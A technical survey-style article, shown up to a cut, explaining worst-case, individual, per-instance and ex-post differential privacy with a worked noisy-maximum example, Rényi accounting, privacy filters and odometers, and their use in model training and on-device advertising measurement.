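# Per-instance, individual and ex-post differential privacy

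## Differential privacy and the three worst cases in its definition

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing results computed from personal data. Organisations add random noise to the computation, so that the published result (a count, an average, a trained machine-learning model) would be much the same whether or not any one person's record was in the data. A number called epsilon (ε) measures how much the result can depend on one record, and a smaller ε means the result can reveal less about anyone. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (Su, 2024) lists Google, Apple, Microsoft and LinkedIn among the companies that have adopted it. The United States used it for its 2020 census, and NIST (2025), the American standards agency, has issued guidelines for evaluating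 its guarantees.

Epsilon is a worst-case bound on privacy loss over every dataset on which the algorithm might run, every person who might be in it and every result that might come out. This makes the guarantee strong, but epsilon can be a poor description of how much privacy a particular person lost in a particular release. Over the past fifteen years researchers have proposed finer measures, such as individual, per-instance and ex-post differential privacy, which replace part of the worst case with the actual person, data or result. It is often unclear whether such a measure is still a guarantee to the person or only a quantity that the data holder can compute.

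### Neighbouring datasets, epsilon and delta

The definition compares two runs of one algorithm on *neighbouring datasets*, which are identical except that one of them contains one extra person's record. Write D for a dataset, D′ for a neighbour of it, and A for an algorithm that takes a dataset and returns a random output. Then A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every D, every neighbour D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

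Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Either dataset can take the place of D, so the inequality holds in both directions. When δ is zero, the guarantee is called *pure* differential privacy. The probability of an outcome can then grow by a factor of up to about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, about 2.7 when ε is 1, and about 22,000 when ε is 10.

Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, looks at this from the perspective of someone deciding whether to contribute a record. That person may consider some outputs bad for any reason, perhaps because an insurer would raise their premiums after seeing them. Under pure differential privacy, contributing the record changes the probability of a bad output by at most a factor of e^ε, up or down.

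The term δ allows for rare failures. Mironov points out that the same pair (ε, δ) can describe two very different situations. Privacy may get gradually worse as outputs get rarer, with some doubt always remaining about whether a person was in the data, or the algorithm may, with probability δ, reveal the secret completely. The standard recommendation is to keep δ far below 1/N, where N is the number of people in the data.

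Most of the finer measures start from a quantity that belongs to a single output. The *privacy loss* at an output o is the logarithm of how much likelier that output is with the person's record than without it:

loss(o) = log ( Pr[A(D) = o] / Pr[A(D′) = o] )

Here D is the dataset that contains the record, logarithms are natural, and densities replace probabilities for continuous outputs. A positive loss is evidence that the person is in the data, a negative loss is evidence that the person is not, and a loss of zero is no evidence either way. Pure ε-differential privacy requires the loss to always stay between −ε and ε.

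Definitions of neighbouring datasets vary. In the doctoral thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, Desfontaines calls differential privacy *unbounded* when neighbours differ by the addition or removal of one record, and *bounded* when one record changes and the size stays the same. The unbounded version protects a person's presence in the data, while the bounded version protects only the contents of their record. Su's example is bounded: one dataset has Alice's data where the other has Anne's. Replacing a record amounts to removing it and adding another, so a pure bound of ε for addition and removal becomes 2ε for replacement, and epsilons from papers with different conventions are not directly comparable. From here on, neighbours differ by addition or removal, except where a source uses replacement.

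### Sensitivity, noise and a running example

The amount of noise an algorithm needs depends on how much one record can change the quantity it releases. The largest such change, over all pairs of neighbouring datasets, is the *global sensitivity*. A count of people with some illness has global sensitivity 1, because adding or removing one person changes it by at most 1. The classic method for pure differential privacy adds noise from a Laplace distribution (two exponential curves back to back) whose scale is the global sensitivity divided by ε.

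Suppose every record is a number from 0 to 100, and a data holder wants to publish the largest one. An empty dataset has maximum 0 by convention. The actual dataset contains three people's values, 10, 40 and 90. The data holder adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 50 to the maximum and publishes the sum. The example is unrealistic, but the arithmetic is easy and the various notions of privacy loss give usefully different values.

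The global sensitivity is 100. A dataset with a single person whose value is 100 has maximum 100, and when that person leaves, the maximum drops to 0. For neighbouring datasets with maxima m and m′, and noise of standard deviation σ, the privacy loss at output o works out as

(m − m′) · (2o − m − m′) / (2σ²)

In the example 2σ² is 5,000, so for the pair with maxima 100 and 0, the loss at o is (2o − 100)/50. This is 1.6 at an output of 90 and 10 at an output of 300. The loss keeps growing with o, so no finite epsilon covers every output. This is why Gaussian noise never gives pure differential privacy, as Mironov notes. Delta allows for very unlikely outputs such as these. Even if the true maximum is 100, an output of 300 or more takes noise of at least four standard deviations, which happens about three times in 100,000.

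Gaussian noise is still popular. Its extreme values are much rarer than those of Laplace noise with the same standard deviation, and sums of independent Gaussian variables are also Gaussian. The noise also only has to be scaled to the sensitivity measured in Euclidean distance, which matters when the output is a long list of numbers, such as a model's gradient.

### Epsilon as a limit on an attacker's test

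*Per-instance Differential Privacy* (Wang, 2017) describes the standard attacker as someone who knows everything except whether one target person is in the dataset. After seeing the output, the attacker must decide whether the algorithm ran on the data with or without the target. The best method is a likelihood-ratio test, which computes how much likelier the output is with the target than without and decides that the target is present if the ratio passes some threshold. The privacy loss is the logarithm of this ratio, so it measures the attacker's evidence.

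An attacker of this kind can make two errors. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) calls it a false positive to conclude that the target is in the data when they are not, and a false negative to miss a target who is there. Differential privacy prevents both error rates from being small at once. According to *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025), multiplying either error rate by e^ε and adding the other gives at least 1 − δ.

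If δ = 0 and the attacker's two error rates are equal, this relation caps the attacker's accuracy at e^ε / (1 + e^ε). At an epsilon of 0.1 the cap is 52.5 per cent, barely better than a coin toss. It rises to 73 per cent at an epsilon of 1 and 99.995 per cent at 10. In *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy*, Redberg and Wang (2021) cite an example where the attacker reaches 88 per cent at an epsilon of 2, and a ceiling of 99.3 per cent at 5. Both figures agree with the formula. They add that real systems have run at levels like these or higher. In 2017 Tang and colleagues found that Apple's system allowed a total daily loss as high as 6 on one version of its Mac software and 14 on one version of its phone software.

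These caps apply to the best possible attack in the worst possible situation. They don't measure what a typical attacker achieves or how exposed a typical person is. The attacker's prior belief also matters. Mironov gives the Bayesian version of the guarantee, in which the odds that the attacker assigns to one dataset over its neighbour can shift by at most a factor of e^ε. At an epsilon of 2, an attacker who initially believes there is a one in a thousand chance that the target is present can raise that estimate to at most about 0.7 per cent.

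Differential privacy also does not limit inferences that could be drawn about a person without their record, and it was never meant to. In Su's example, a study that establishes the link between smoking and lung cancer lets anyone predict something sensitive about a smoker, but it would have found the same link without that smoker's record.

### Post-processing, composition and the Rényi form

Two properties make differential privacy usable in practice. One is *post-processing*, which means that further computation on a published output cannot increase the privacy loss, so long as the computation does not go back to the data. If the data holder in the example rounds the noisy maximum, or replaces a negative value with 0, the guarantee still holds. Su treats this property as an axiom for any sensible definition of privacy and shows that it rules out the Wasserstein distance, a common measure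 of how far apart two probability distributions are. Doubling the published number would double the distance without revealing anything new.

The other property is *composition*. If one algorithm is ε₁-differentially private and another is ε₂-differentially private, then publishing both results is (ε₁ + ε₂)-differentially private, even when the analyst picks the second algorithm after seeing the first result. People therefore speak of a *privacy budget* that each release uses up.

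For (ε, δ) guarantees the bookkeeping is messier. A single use of Gaussian noise satisfies a whole curve of guarantees, with a smaller ε for each larger δ, and adding up many releases means choosing points on many such curves. Mironov's answer was *Rényi differential privacy*, which measures the distance between the two output distributions with the Rényi divergence. For distributions P and Q and an order α greater than 1, this is

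D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log E[(P(o)/Q(o))^α], with the expectation over outputs o from Q

The ratio in the formula is again the likelihood ratio. At a finite order α, the formula takes a kind of average of this ratio over all outputs, and a higher α gives large ratios more weight. An algorithm satisfies (α, ρ)-Rényi differential privacy if the divergence is at most ρ for all pairs of neighbouring datasets. As α goes to infinity, only the largest ratio counts, and Rényi differential privacy becomes pure differential privacy.

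If a record shifts the true value by Δ and the Gaussian noise has standard deviation σ, the Rényi divergence of order α is α·Δ²/(2σ²). Losses of the same order add up over repeated releases, post-processing never increases them, and a Rényi loss ρ of order α converts into an (ε, δ) guarantee with ε = ρ + log(1/δ)/(α − 1). *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) formalizes composition, post-processing and the Gaussian result in a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs step by step.

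In the running example, the Rényi loss at order 2 with a standard deviation of 50 is the squared sensitivity divided by 2,500, which is 4 for the global sensitivity of 100. Publishing the noisy maximum a second time, with fresh noise, would bring the total to 8. For a single release, converting the loss of 4 at a δ of one in 100,000 gives an epsilon of about 15.5. A better choice of order (about 3.4) lowers this to about 11.6, which is still hardly a guarantee by ordinary standards.

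Rényi figures do not always rank algorithms by how easily an attacker could tell the two datasets apart. Su gives a pair of mechanisms, one Gaussian and one a biased coin, where the Gaussian has the larger Rényi divergence at every order but, by one standard measure, makes the two datasets harder to tell apart. The ranking holds in the running example because all the figures come from the same noise, and a larger shift always makes the attacker's task easier.

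### Three maxima, and what happens without them

Write z for a person's record, and D ± z for the dataset D after adding z, or after removing it if it was already there. For pure differential privacy, the smallest valid epsilon is then

ε = max over D, max over z, max over o of | log ( Pr[A(D) = o] / Pr[A(D ± z) = o] ) |

Strictly, these are suprema, since a largest value need not exist. Finding epsilon means finding the dataset in which a single record can matter most, the person whose record matters most there, and the output that is the strongest evidence. The three seldom occur together in real data. In the running example, the worst case is a person with the value 100 who is alone in the data or appears only with people whose value is 0. The real data contain three people, none with the value 100.

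Wang argues for a finer measure because the worst-case epsilon can be much higher than the epsilon for a particular dataset. An algorithm with an epsilon of 10 for the worst pair of neighbouring datasets may have an epsilon of only 0.1 on a well-behaved one. An attacker could be nearly certain at the first value but do little better than chance at the second. The size of the gap depends on the problem. Wang notes that there is none for a count, since one person changes the count by the same amount whatever the rest of the data look like. In statistical estimation and machine learning, the worst-case epsilon can be orders of magnitude too high.

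The maxima are useful, however, because they make epsilon cover every dataset and every person. A data holder can therefore state epsilon before collecting any data, and its value reveals nothing about anyone. A loss computed from real data has neither advantage. In the running example, anyone who knows the noise level could work out from one person's loss of 3.24 that the person's value is 90.

The notions in the rest of this literature differ in which maxima they keep.

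The *individual loss* fixes the person's data and takes the worst case over datasets. A person with the value 10 can move the maximum by at most 10, reached when everyone else has 0 or nobody else is there. The same reasoning gives 40 and 90 for the other two people. The three individual Rényi losses of order 2 are 0.04, 0.64 and 3.24. Each bounds that person's loss in any dataset they might be part of, and only the last is close to the worst-case 4.

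One can instead fix the dataset and keep the maximum over persons. Soria-Comas, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2016) argue for this in *Individual Differential Privacy*, since the data holder answers questions only about the dataset it actually has. The largest change one person can cause in the answer on that dataset is the *local sensitivity*, the single-dataset counterpart of global sensitivity. Their paper considers replacing a record, while the figures here use addition and removal. In the example, removing the person with 90 lowers the maximum from 90 to 40, and adding a person could raise it by at most 10, so the local sensitivity is 50 and the *dataset-specific loss* is 1.

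Fixing both the dataset and the person gives Wang's *per-instance loss*. If either the person with 10 or the person with 40 leaves, the maximum is still 90, so the output has the same distribution with or without that person. Each of them therefore has a loss of exactly 0, and even the all-knowing attacker learns nothing about their presence from the output. The person with 90 has a loss of 1. Wang calls the shift in the maximum when a person leaves, here 0, 0 and 50, the *per-instance sensitivity*.

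So far, the Rényi divergence has averaged over all possible outputs. An *ex-post loss* uses only the output that came out. Ligett and colleagues introduced it in 2017, still taking the maximum over datasets and persons. Suppose the published number is 90. This output best separates the neighbouring datasets with maxima of 90 and 0, for which the formula for Gaussian noise gives a loss of (90 − 0) · (180 − 90) / 5,000 = 1.62. The pair with maxima of 100 and 0 gives slightly less, the 1.6 found earlier, because an output of 90 is more likely when the maximum is 90 than when it is 100.

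Redberg and Wang then fixed the output, the dataset and the person together. In the actual data, the maximum is 90 with the person whose value is 90 and 40 without them, so that person's *ex-post per-instance loss* at the output 90 is (90 − 40) · (180 − 130) / 5,000 = 0.5. The other two people's loss is 0 at any output.

The figures 1.62 and 0.5 are logarithms of a likelihood ratio at one output, while the Rényi figures summarise the ratio over all outputs at order 2. The two kinds of figure are on different scales, so the 0.5 should not be read as half of that person's per-instance loss of 1. If the noise had produced an output of 65, midway between 40 and 90, the person's ex-post loss would have been 0, and at an output of 140 it would have been 1.5. The Rényi loss would have been 1 in both cases.

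Two further notions fit the pattern less neatly. In *personalised* differential privacy (Jorgensen and colleagues, 2015), each person or record has a limit, set in advance, that the algorithm must respect in every dataset. This *assigned budget* is a requirement on the algorithm, whereas the other notions measure what an algorithm does. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yu, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) defines the *output-specific individual loss* for models trained in many noisy steps. This loss fixes both the person's data and the sequence of intermediate models that the training run produced. A single release, as in the example, has no earlier history to fix, so the notion reduces to the individual loss.

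### One name for several notions

The phrase "individual differential privacy" has at least three meanings in the literature. Soria-Comas and colleagues use it to mean the guarantee for one fixed dataset, with every person as a possible neighbour. *Conciliating Privacy and Utility in Data Releases via Individual Differential Privacy* (2023) still uses it this way. *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter* (Feldman and Zrnic, 2020) uses "individual Rényi differential privacy" for nearly the reverse, a bound for one person's fixed data over all datasets up to a given size that contain them. It also gives a second definition under the same name, with "per-instance" in brackets, for one person in one dataset. Yu and colleagues use "individual" for their output-specific notion. A reader who saw only "individual loss" could not tell whether the person with 40 in the example has a loss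 of 1, 0.64 or 0.

The term "personalised" has a similar problem. Wang uses it for the loss that a given person's data incur, as do Redberg and Wang, and both papers credit it to Ghosh and Roth, to Ebadi and colleagues and to Liu and colleagues. Desfontaines lists papers by the same three groups, along with one by Jorgensen and colleagues, as independent inventions of a guarantee with a preset level for each person. Feldman and Zrnic note that Ghosh and Roth's definition depends only on a person's position in the list, not on the value of their record. The title of *INO-SGD* (2026) uses "individualized differential privacy", and Desfontaines mentions "conditioned differential privacy" as another name for the dataset-specific notion.

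The table avoids these names where it can. "Outputs" under the maxima refers to the pure form of each definition. The (ε, δ) forms set aside a small probability, and the Rényi figures in the last column average over outputs. Those figures are of order 2 unless marked as log ratios. Where a table row has three figures, they are for the people with 10, 40 and 90.

| Notion | What is fixed | What is maximised | Who proposed it | In the example |
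|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case guarantee | Nothing | Datasets, persons, outputs | Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith; Rényi form by Mironov | 4 |
| Individual loss | The person's data | Datasets, outputs | Ebadi and colleagues; Rényi form by Feldman and Zrnic | 0.04, 0.64, 3.24 |
| Assigned budget | The person or type of record, with a preset limit | Datasets, outputs | Jorgensen and colleagues, among others | A limit to meet, so no figure |
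| Dataset-specific loss | The dataset | Persons, outputs | Soria-Comas and colleagues | 1 |
| Per-instance loss | The dataset and the person | Outputs | Wang | 0, 0, 1 |
| Ex-post loss | The output | Datasets, persons | Ligett and colleagues | 1.62 at output 90 (log ratio) |
| Ex-post per-instance loss | The output, the dataset and the person | Nothing | Redberg and Wang | 0, 0, 0.5 at output 90 (log ratios) |
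| Output-specific individual loss | The person's data and the training history | Datasets, the last step's output | Yu and colleagues | Same as the individual loss |

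## Losses set by a person's own data, and how they are added up

The individual loss holds one person's record fixed and takes the worst case over everyone else's data. In the Rényi form that Feldman and Zrnic use, an algorithm A has an individual loss of at most ρ at order α for a record X if

D_α(A(S) ‖ A(S without X)) ≤ ρ and D_α(A(S without X) ‖ A(S)) ≤ ρ

for every dataset S that contains X and has no more than n records. In the running example it was 0.04, 0.64 and 3.24 for the people with 10, 40 and 90. If the bound ρ holds for every record that anyone could have, the algorithm satisfies ordinary Rényi differential privacy.

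Each person's privacy loss is easy to deal with for a single release. The total is harder to work out when the data holder publishes many results and chooses each one after seeing the earlier ones.

### Early versions of the idea

*Selling Privacy at Auction* (Ghosh and Roth, 2010) gives an early definition of a separate privacy loss for each person. In its setting, an analyst wants to count how many of n people have an embarrassing medical condition. A hospital already holds the answers, so nobody can lie about them. The analyst must pay people for the privacy they lose, and each person has their own price, so each needs their own loss. An algorithm is ε_i-private for person i if changing the i-th record to any value changes the probability of any event by a factor of at most e^(ε_i).

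The bound covers every value that person i might hold, so no one can learn anything from ε_i about the value they actually hold. Under this definition, all three people in the running example have the same loss, 4, because any of them could have had the value 100.

Ghosh and Roth then worked out how much privacy loss an accurate count requires. If the estimate must be within αn/4 of the truth with probability at least 2/3, at least (1 − α)n people must each have a loss of 1/(αn) or more. With 10,000 people and α = 0.1, keeping the error within 250 that often means that at least 9,000 people each have a loss of at least 0.001.

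To prove this by contradiction, suppose more than αn people had smaller losses than that. At least half of them share the same answer, say "no". Changing αn/2 of those answers to "yes" moves the true count by αn/2. The losses of the people whose answers changed add up to less than 1/2, so the estimate still lands near the old count with probability at least 2/(3√e), or about 0.40. The estimate is therefore wrong about the new count more than a third of the time, which contradicts the accuracy requirement.

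Up to constant factors, this much privacy is also enough. The analyst can buy a loss of 1/(αn) from (1 − α)n people, count their answers, add αn/2 to allow for everyone else, and add Laplace noise of scale αn. Taking a small random sample doesn't avoid the lower bound, because anyone who might end up in the sample has a positive loss. The problem therefore becomes an ordinary procurement auction, in which the analyst buys from the people with the lowest prices.

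The auction fails when people's bids reveal private information. A patient who has just seen an oncologist may start to value privacy more, and their bid would then depend on their health. Ghosh and Roth proved that if bids also count as private data, no mechanism that always covers people's costs can achieve any useful accuracy.

Ebadi, Sands and Schneider (2015), in *Differential Privacy: Now it's Getting Personal*, let the bound on privacy loss depend on the content of the record. Their definition uses a function E that gives every possible record r its own level, and adding or removing r may change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^(E(r)). The largest value of E is an ordinary epsilon for the algorithm. They wanted the function to track losses more precisely. A query that uses only records in some set adds no privacy loss for records outside it, so a question about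 the drinking habits of adults adds none for Adrian, who is 13.

This saving disappears under a single global budget. In their example, an analyst studies people with blood type AB-negative on Monday and smokers on Tuesday. AB-negative people make up about 0.6 per cent of the population, but Monday's study has already used up budget for everybody, including the smokers whose data it never touched.

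The ProPer system keeps a separate budget for each record. It tracks which person each derived record came from, and for each query it deducts from that person's budget the query's epsilon times the number of their records in the table. When a query would take someone over budget, ProPer drops that person's records and answers with the rest. It must do this silently because a person's remaining budget depends on which queries their data matched. An analyst who saw that somebody had run out after a study of AB-negative patients would learn that person's blood type. The levels E(r) are limits that someone chooses in advance, as the next section discusses.

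### Individual sensitivity

The matching notion for functions is *individual sensitivity*, the largest change in a function's value from adding or removing one specific entry. *Individual Sensitivity Preprocessing for Data Privacy* (Cummings and Durfee, 2018) introduced it, along with a way to lower it. Given a function f and a target sensitivity for each entry, the method builds a new function g that meets the targets and stays as close to f as possible. It starts at the empty dataset, where g equals f, and works up to larger ones. For each larger dataset, it uses the values of g on the datasets with one entry fewer to find the range that meets all the targets, then picks the point in that range closest to f's value on that dataset.

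For the maximum of 10, 40 and 90, let the target be 30 for every entry. On single records g is 10, 30 and 30. On the pairs it is 40 for {10, 40}, 40 for {10, 90} and 60 for {40, 90}. On the full dataset g can be anywhere from 30 to 70, so it takes 70, the value closest to the true maximum of 90. This introduces an error of 20 before any noise is added. But the sensitivity falls from 100 to 30, so noise of standard deviation 15 gives the same worst-case Rényi loss that previously required a standard deviation of 50.

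Cummings and Durfee prove that the largest error of g is at most twice the largest error of the best function that meets the same targets. In general, the construction takes time exponential in the number of records because it visits every subset of them, and they show that matching its accuracy is NP-hard. They found fast versions for the mean, the median, the maximum and some other common statistics. These versions use the same target for every entry, but Cummings and Durfee expect them to extend to targets that differ between entries.

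### The loss from a noisy sum

Most uses of individual losses involve a sum with Gaussian noise. Each person's record X_i contributes a list of numbers q(X_i), such as a survey answer coded as 0 or 1, or a gradient in model training. The data holder publishes the total plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Removing person i subtracts q(X_i) from the mean of the output distribution and changes nothing else.

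Only the length of that shift matters, so suppose it lies along one axis and write μ for its length. Let Q be the bell curve centred at 0 and P the one centred at μ. The likelihood ratio at output o, raised to the power α, is

(P(o)/Q(o))^α = exp( α(2oμ − μ²) / (2σ²) )

Its average over outputs from Q is exp((α² − α)μ²/(2σ²)). Taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 leaves the individual loss

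ρ_i = α · ‖q(X_i)‖² / (2σ²)

This is the earlier formula for Gaussian noise, with the norm of the person's contribution as the shift. Other people's data don't appear in it because they add the same amount to both totals. The individual loss and the per-instance loss are therefore equal for sums, although they can differ for the maximum, as the running example showed.

Feldman and Zrnic warn that a bound on the individual loss does not by itself give the person any formal privacy guarantee, because the loss depends on the sensitive value being protected.

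In the running example, suppose the person with 10 is alone in the data and the published number is 0. This output gives almost no evidence of whether a record of 10 is present, since the log ratio is −0.02. But an observer may know that the person is in the data and wonder whether their value is 10 or 90. The log ratio is then 1.6 in favour of 10, so the output is about five times as likely if the value is 10 as if it is 90. The small loss of the record 10 does not limit this inference. The data holder also could not have promised the person a loss of 0.04 before learning their value.

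### Why the losses are hard to add up

Ordinary composition lets an analyst choose the second algorithm after seeing the first result, but the analyst must fix the size of each loss in advance. This is a mild condition for worst-case losses, because the analyst can decide beforehand that every release will have an epsilon of, say, 0.1, and then run any algorithm that satisfies that bound.

A person's individual loss at one step can depend on the noise in earlier steps. Suppose the data holder publishes the noisy maximum. If it is above 60, they next publish a noisy count of the people with values over 80, and otherwise a noisy count of the people with values under 20. The noise in the first release determines whether the person with value 90 is in the second count, so their loss in the second step is random. The same is true at every step of training a model by gradient descent, because a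 person's gradient depends on the current model, which depends on all the earlier noise.

One could use the largest loss the person might have over everything the analyst might do at that step. In the example, the people with 10 and 90 would then both be assigned a loss for a count that may leave them out. Feldman and Zrnic point out that this is likely to cancel most of the benefit of individual accounting. Wang's composition result for per-instance losses has the same weakness because it also needs losses fixed in advance. Feldman and Zrnic needed a composition theorem for losses that depend on earlier outputs.

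### Filters and odometers

Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) had already studied this problem for worst-case losses in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*. They imagine an analyst who asks counting questions one after another, each answered with ε-differential privacy, and stops when an answer passes some threshold. Nobody knows how many questions there will be, so no finite epsilon describes the whole procedure in advance. They ask whether an analyst who stopped after k questions can then apply the composition theorem as if k had been planned.

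They defined two tools for this situation. A *privacy filter* takes a fixed budget (ε, δ) and, before each release, outputs whether to continue or halt. The accumulated loss never exceeds ε, except with probability δ. A *privacy odometer* gives a running upper bound on the loss so far, without a budget. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound is correct whenever the analyst stops.

If epsilons are simply added, the theorem can be applied afterwards, and the running total serves as both filter and odometer. But losses vary in sign and partly cancel over many releases, so the *advanced composition* theorem can give a tighter bound than simple addition. For 10,000 releases with an epsilon of 0.01 each, simple addition gives a total epsilon of 100, while advanced composition gives about 5.8 at a δ of one in 100,000.

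Advanced composition fails when the analyst uses earlier results to decide when to stop. In the proof by Rogers and colleagues, the analyst repeatedly runs a coin-flipping mechanism with a tiny privacy loss and stops as soon as the total loss is unusually high for the number of rounds so far. Such an excess is very unlikely at any one round picked in advance, but it is more likely to happen at some round, and an odometer has to account for that larger probability.

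They show that this makes every odometer's bound looser than advanced composition. The one they construct is looser by a factor of at most √(log log n), which is about 1.6 for a million people. When δ is far below 1/n, as it usually should be, the gap disappears. A filter can match advanced composition up to constants, because its guarantee has to hold for only one level of loss. According to *DDUO* (2021), which describes a tool that tracks a program's privacy loss as it runs, choosing the parameters along the way does not loosen the bound under basic composition and gives slightly worse constants under advanced composition.

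### The Rényi filter

Feldman and Zrnic found that with Rényi losses the filter can again simply add up the losses. Let ρ_t be the Rényi loss of order α at step t, which may depend in any way on the earlier outputs. If the sum ρ_1 + … + ρ_k never exceeds B, whatever the outputs are, then the whole sequence of releases has a Rényi loss of at most B. The filter therefore halts before any step that would push the total above B.

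The proof follows a single quantity through the run. Compare the algorithm on two datasets, one with a person and one without. Let R_t be the likelihood ratio of the first t outputs, and define

M_t = R_t^α · exp( −(α − 1)(ρ_1 + … + ρ_t) )

with outputs drawn from the run without the person. Step t multiplies R_t^α by a random factor. By the definition of the Rényi divergence, the average of that factor, given the earlier outputs, is at most exp((α − 1)ρ_t). The second term in M_t shrinks by exactly this amount, and ρ_t is already known before step t runs. So M_t never grows on average. It starts at 1, and its average at the end is therefore at most 1.

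Since the losses add up to at most B, the average of R_k^α is at most exp((α − 1)B). Taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 gives a divergence of at most B. The same argument with the two datasets swapped bounds the divergence in the other direction.

M_t is a supermartingale, which means that its expected next value, given the outputs so far, is at most its current value. The filter decides whether to halt before each release, using only outputs that are already public, so the optional stopping theorem applies. Halting early therefore cannot raise the expected value of M_t above its starting value.

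Converted to (ε, δ) terms, Feldman and Zrnic's filter is tighter than the earlier one by Rogers and colleagues. If each release has an ε of 0.01 and the total budget is ε = 1 with δ = 1 in 100,000, simple addition allows 100 releases, the filter by Rogers and colleagues allows fewer than 190, and Feldman and Zrnic's allows 416. Advanced composition allows about 400 when the analyst fixes the number and size of the releases beforehand, so at these settings choosing them along the way does not reduce the number allowed.

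They also built a rough odometer out of filters. It gives the analyst a small budget Δ and starts a new one whenever that runs out. When the m-th budget runs out, the total loss is at most mΔ. A smaller Δ gives a finer reading but causes more restarts, each of which wastes a little budget. Lécuyer later used a similar construction to get a full odometer in the sense of Rogers and colleagues.

### Individual accounting with a uniform guarantee

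The filter theorem lets a data holder track each person's privacy loss separately. Suppose the data holder publishes noisy sums of gradients, clips every gradient to a norm of at most 1, and uses noise of standard deviation 10. At order 2, a record with gradient norm g then loses g²/100 per step. With a budget of 1, a record whose norm is always 1 loses 0.01 per step and can be used for 100 steps, while a record whose norm is always 0.2 loses 0.0004 per step and can be used for 2,500. A record whose norm drops from 1 to 0.2 after 50 steps, because the model has come to fit it better, can be used for 1,300 steps. Worst-case accounting would assign every record a loss of 0.01 per step and stop the whole analysis after 100 steps.

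At each step, the data holder computes every person's individual loss, given the outputs so far, and uses only the records of people whose total loss would stay within the limit. Everyone else incurs no loss from that step and stays in the dataset, because a later step may have a small enough loss to include them.

The resulting guarantee is ordinary Rényi differential privacy with the same bound B for everyone, even though losses are tracked individually. Suppose two runs have produced the same outputs so far, and their datasets differ only in that one includes a certain person. Whether anyone else can still take part depends only on their own record and those outputs, so the two runs use the same records at the next step, except possibly for that person's. If that person takes part, the step adds at most the loss the data holder recorded for them. If they don't, the two runs are identical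 at that step and it adds nothing. Their total loss is therefore at most B. Since this holds for every person in every dataset, it is the worst-case guarantee.

This also removes the problem Feldman and Zrnic warn about. The data holder can promise B to everyone before seeing any data, whether a person's record is 10 or 90. The losses that depend on people's values are used only for calculations inside the system.

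The argument needs the worst case over datasets in the definition of the individual loss. It fails if the data holder instead counts people's smaller per-instance losses against their budgets. In the running example, suppose everyone has a budget of 1 and the data holder publishes the noisy maximum repeatedly, computing each person's per-instance loss among the records still taking part. The person with 90 loses 1 in the first release and then drops out. The person with 40 loses nothing in the first release and 0.36 in each later one, so their budget covers releases two and three. If the person with 90 had never been in the data, the person with 40 would have lost 0.36 per release from the start and dropped out before release three. The third maximum, before noise, is therefore 40 if the person with 90 was in the data and 10 if not, although that person stopped taking part after the first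 release.

Individual accounting also helps with a long series of yes-or-no questions. For example, a platform might ask every day how many of its users did some new thing, when each user does only a few of these things. Worst-case accounting assigns every user the same privacy loss for every question, so the noise has to cover all 1,000 questions if 1,000 are asked. With individual accounting, a "no" adds 0 to the count and causes no privacy loss. If each user answers "yes" at most ten times, the noise only has to cover ten questions, and its standard deviation falls by a factor of ten. Users with more than ten are still protected because the filter leaves out their later answers, but the counts are then too low.

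### Experiments on handwritten digits and tighter accounting

Feldman and Zrnic tested the method by training a small neural network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Ordinary private gradient descent ran for a planned number of steps. The filtered version ran the same steps and then up to 35 more, using only the images that had budget left. Both had the same ε, with δ at one in 100,000. The table gives the average test accuracy over ten runs, in per cent, without and with the filter.

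| Settings | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for best accuracy | 93.3 → 93.6 | 94.6 → 94.9 | 96.3 → 96.3 |
| Clipping threshold too high | 84.5 → 92.3 | 92.1 → 94.3 | 94.5 → 95.3 |
| Noise too low, so fewer steps | 86.9 → 91.2 | 92.4 → 93.9 | 94.4 → 94.5 |

With well-tuned settings the gains were smaller than the spread between runs, and they were large only when the settings were poor. This makes sense, because worst-case accounting assumes that every image's gradient norm reaches the clipping threshold. When the threshold is too high, few images reach it, and the filter recovers the unused privacy budget. Feldman and Zrnic argue that poor settings are common in practice, for instance when human analysts choose the queries or when the data sit on many people's devices and nobody can tune properly. They present the experiment as a proof of concept, and it is now mainly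 of historical interest. Training on random batches raises further problems, which a later section covers.

*S-BDT* (Peinemann, Kirschte and colleagues, 2023) applied the filter to boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees. It matched the accuracy of the best earlier method with an epsilon about 50 per cent lower on a regression dataset of roughly 4,000 records, and about 30 per cent lower on two classification datasets, all at strict privacy levels. These reductions come from the filter combined with training on random subsamples and a better allocation of the noise.

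Later work also tightened the accounting. Koskela, Tobaben and Honkela moved it to *Gaussian differential privacy*, which measures the privacy of a release by comparing it to the difficulty of telling apart two bell curves of equal width. This description is exact for Gaussian noise, whereas converting Rényi losses to epsilon overstates the epsilon. In the gradient example above, a record that uses up its whole budget has an epsilon of about 5.3 by the Rényi conversion and about 4.4 by the exact Gaussian one, at a δ of one in 100,000. For ordinary (ε, δ) losses, Whitehouse, Ramdas, Rogers and Wu built filters that match advanced composition with the same constants. Their odometers can give bounds that hold at all times at once, but these are looser by a doubly logarithmic factor. Composing losses at the outputs actually released is a separate problem, which belongs with ex-post privacy.

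### Budgets on people's own devices

People can keep track of their own privacy loss because it depends only on their own record and on published outputs. Feldman and Zrnic noted that each user could run a private copy of the filter and stop responding when it halts. The most developed system of this kind measures advertising.

*Cookie Monster* (Tholoniat, Kostopoulou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Ann, a web user who sees an advertisement for running shoes on a news site and later buys a pair. The shoe company wants to know how many purchases each campaign produced. Browsers have been restricting the cookies that used to reveal this, so Apple, Google, Meta and Mozilla designed systems that give the advertiser only noisy totals. In several of these designs, Ann's device stores the advertisements she saw, matches them to her purchase, and sends an encrypted report. A trusted service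 then adds up many people's reports and adds the noise.

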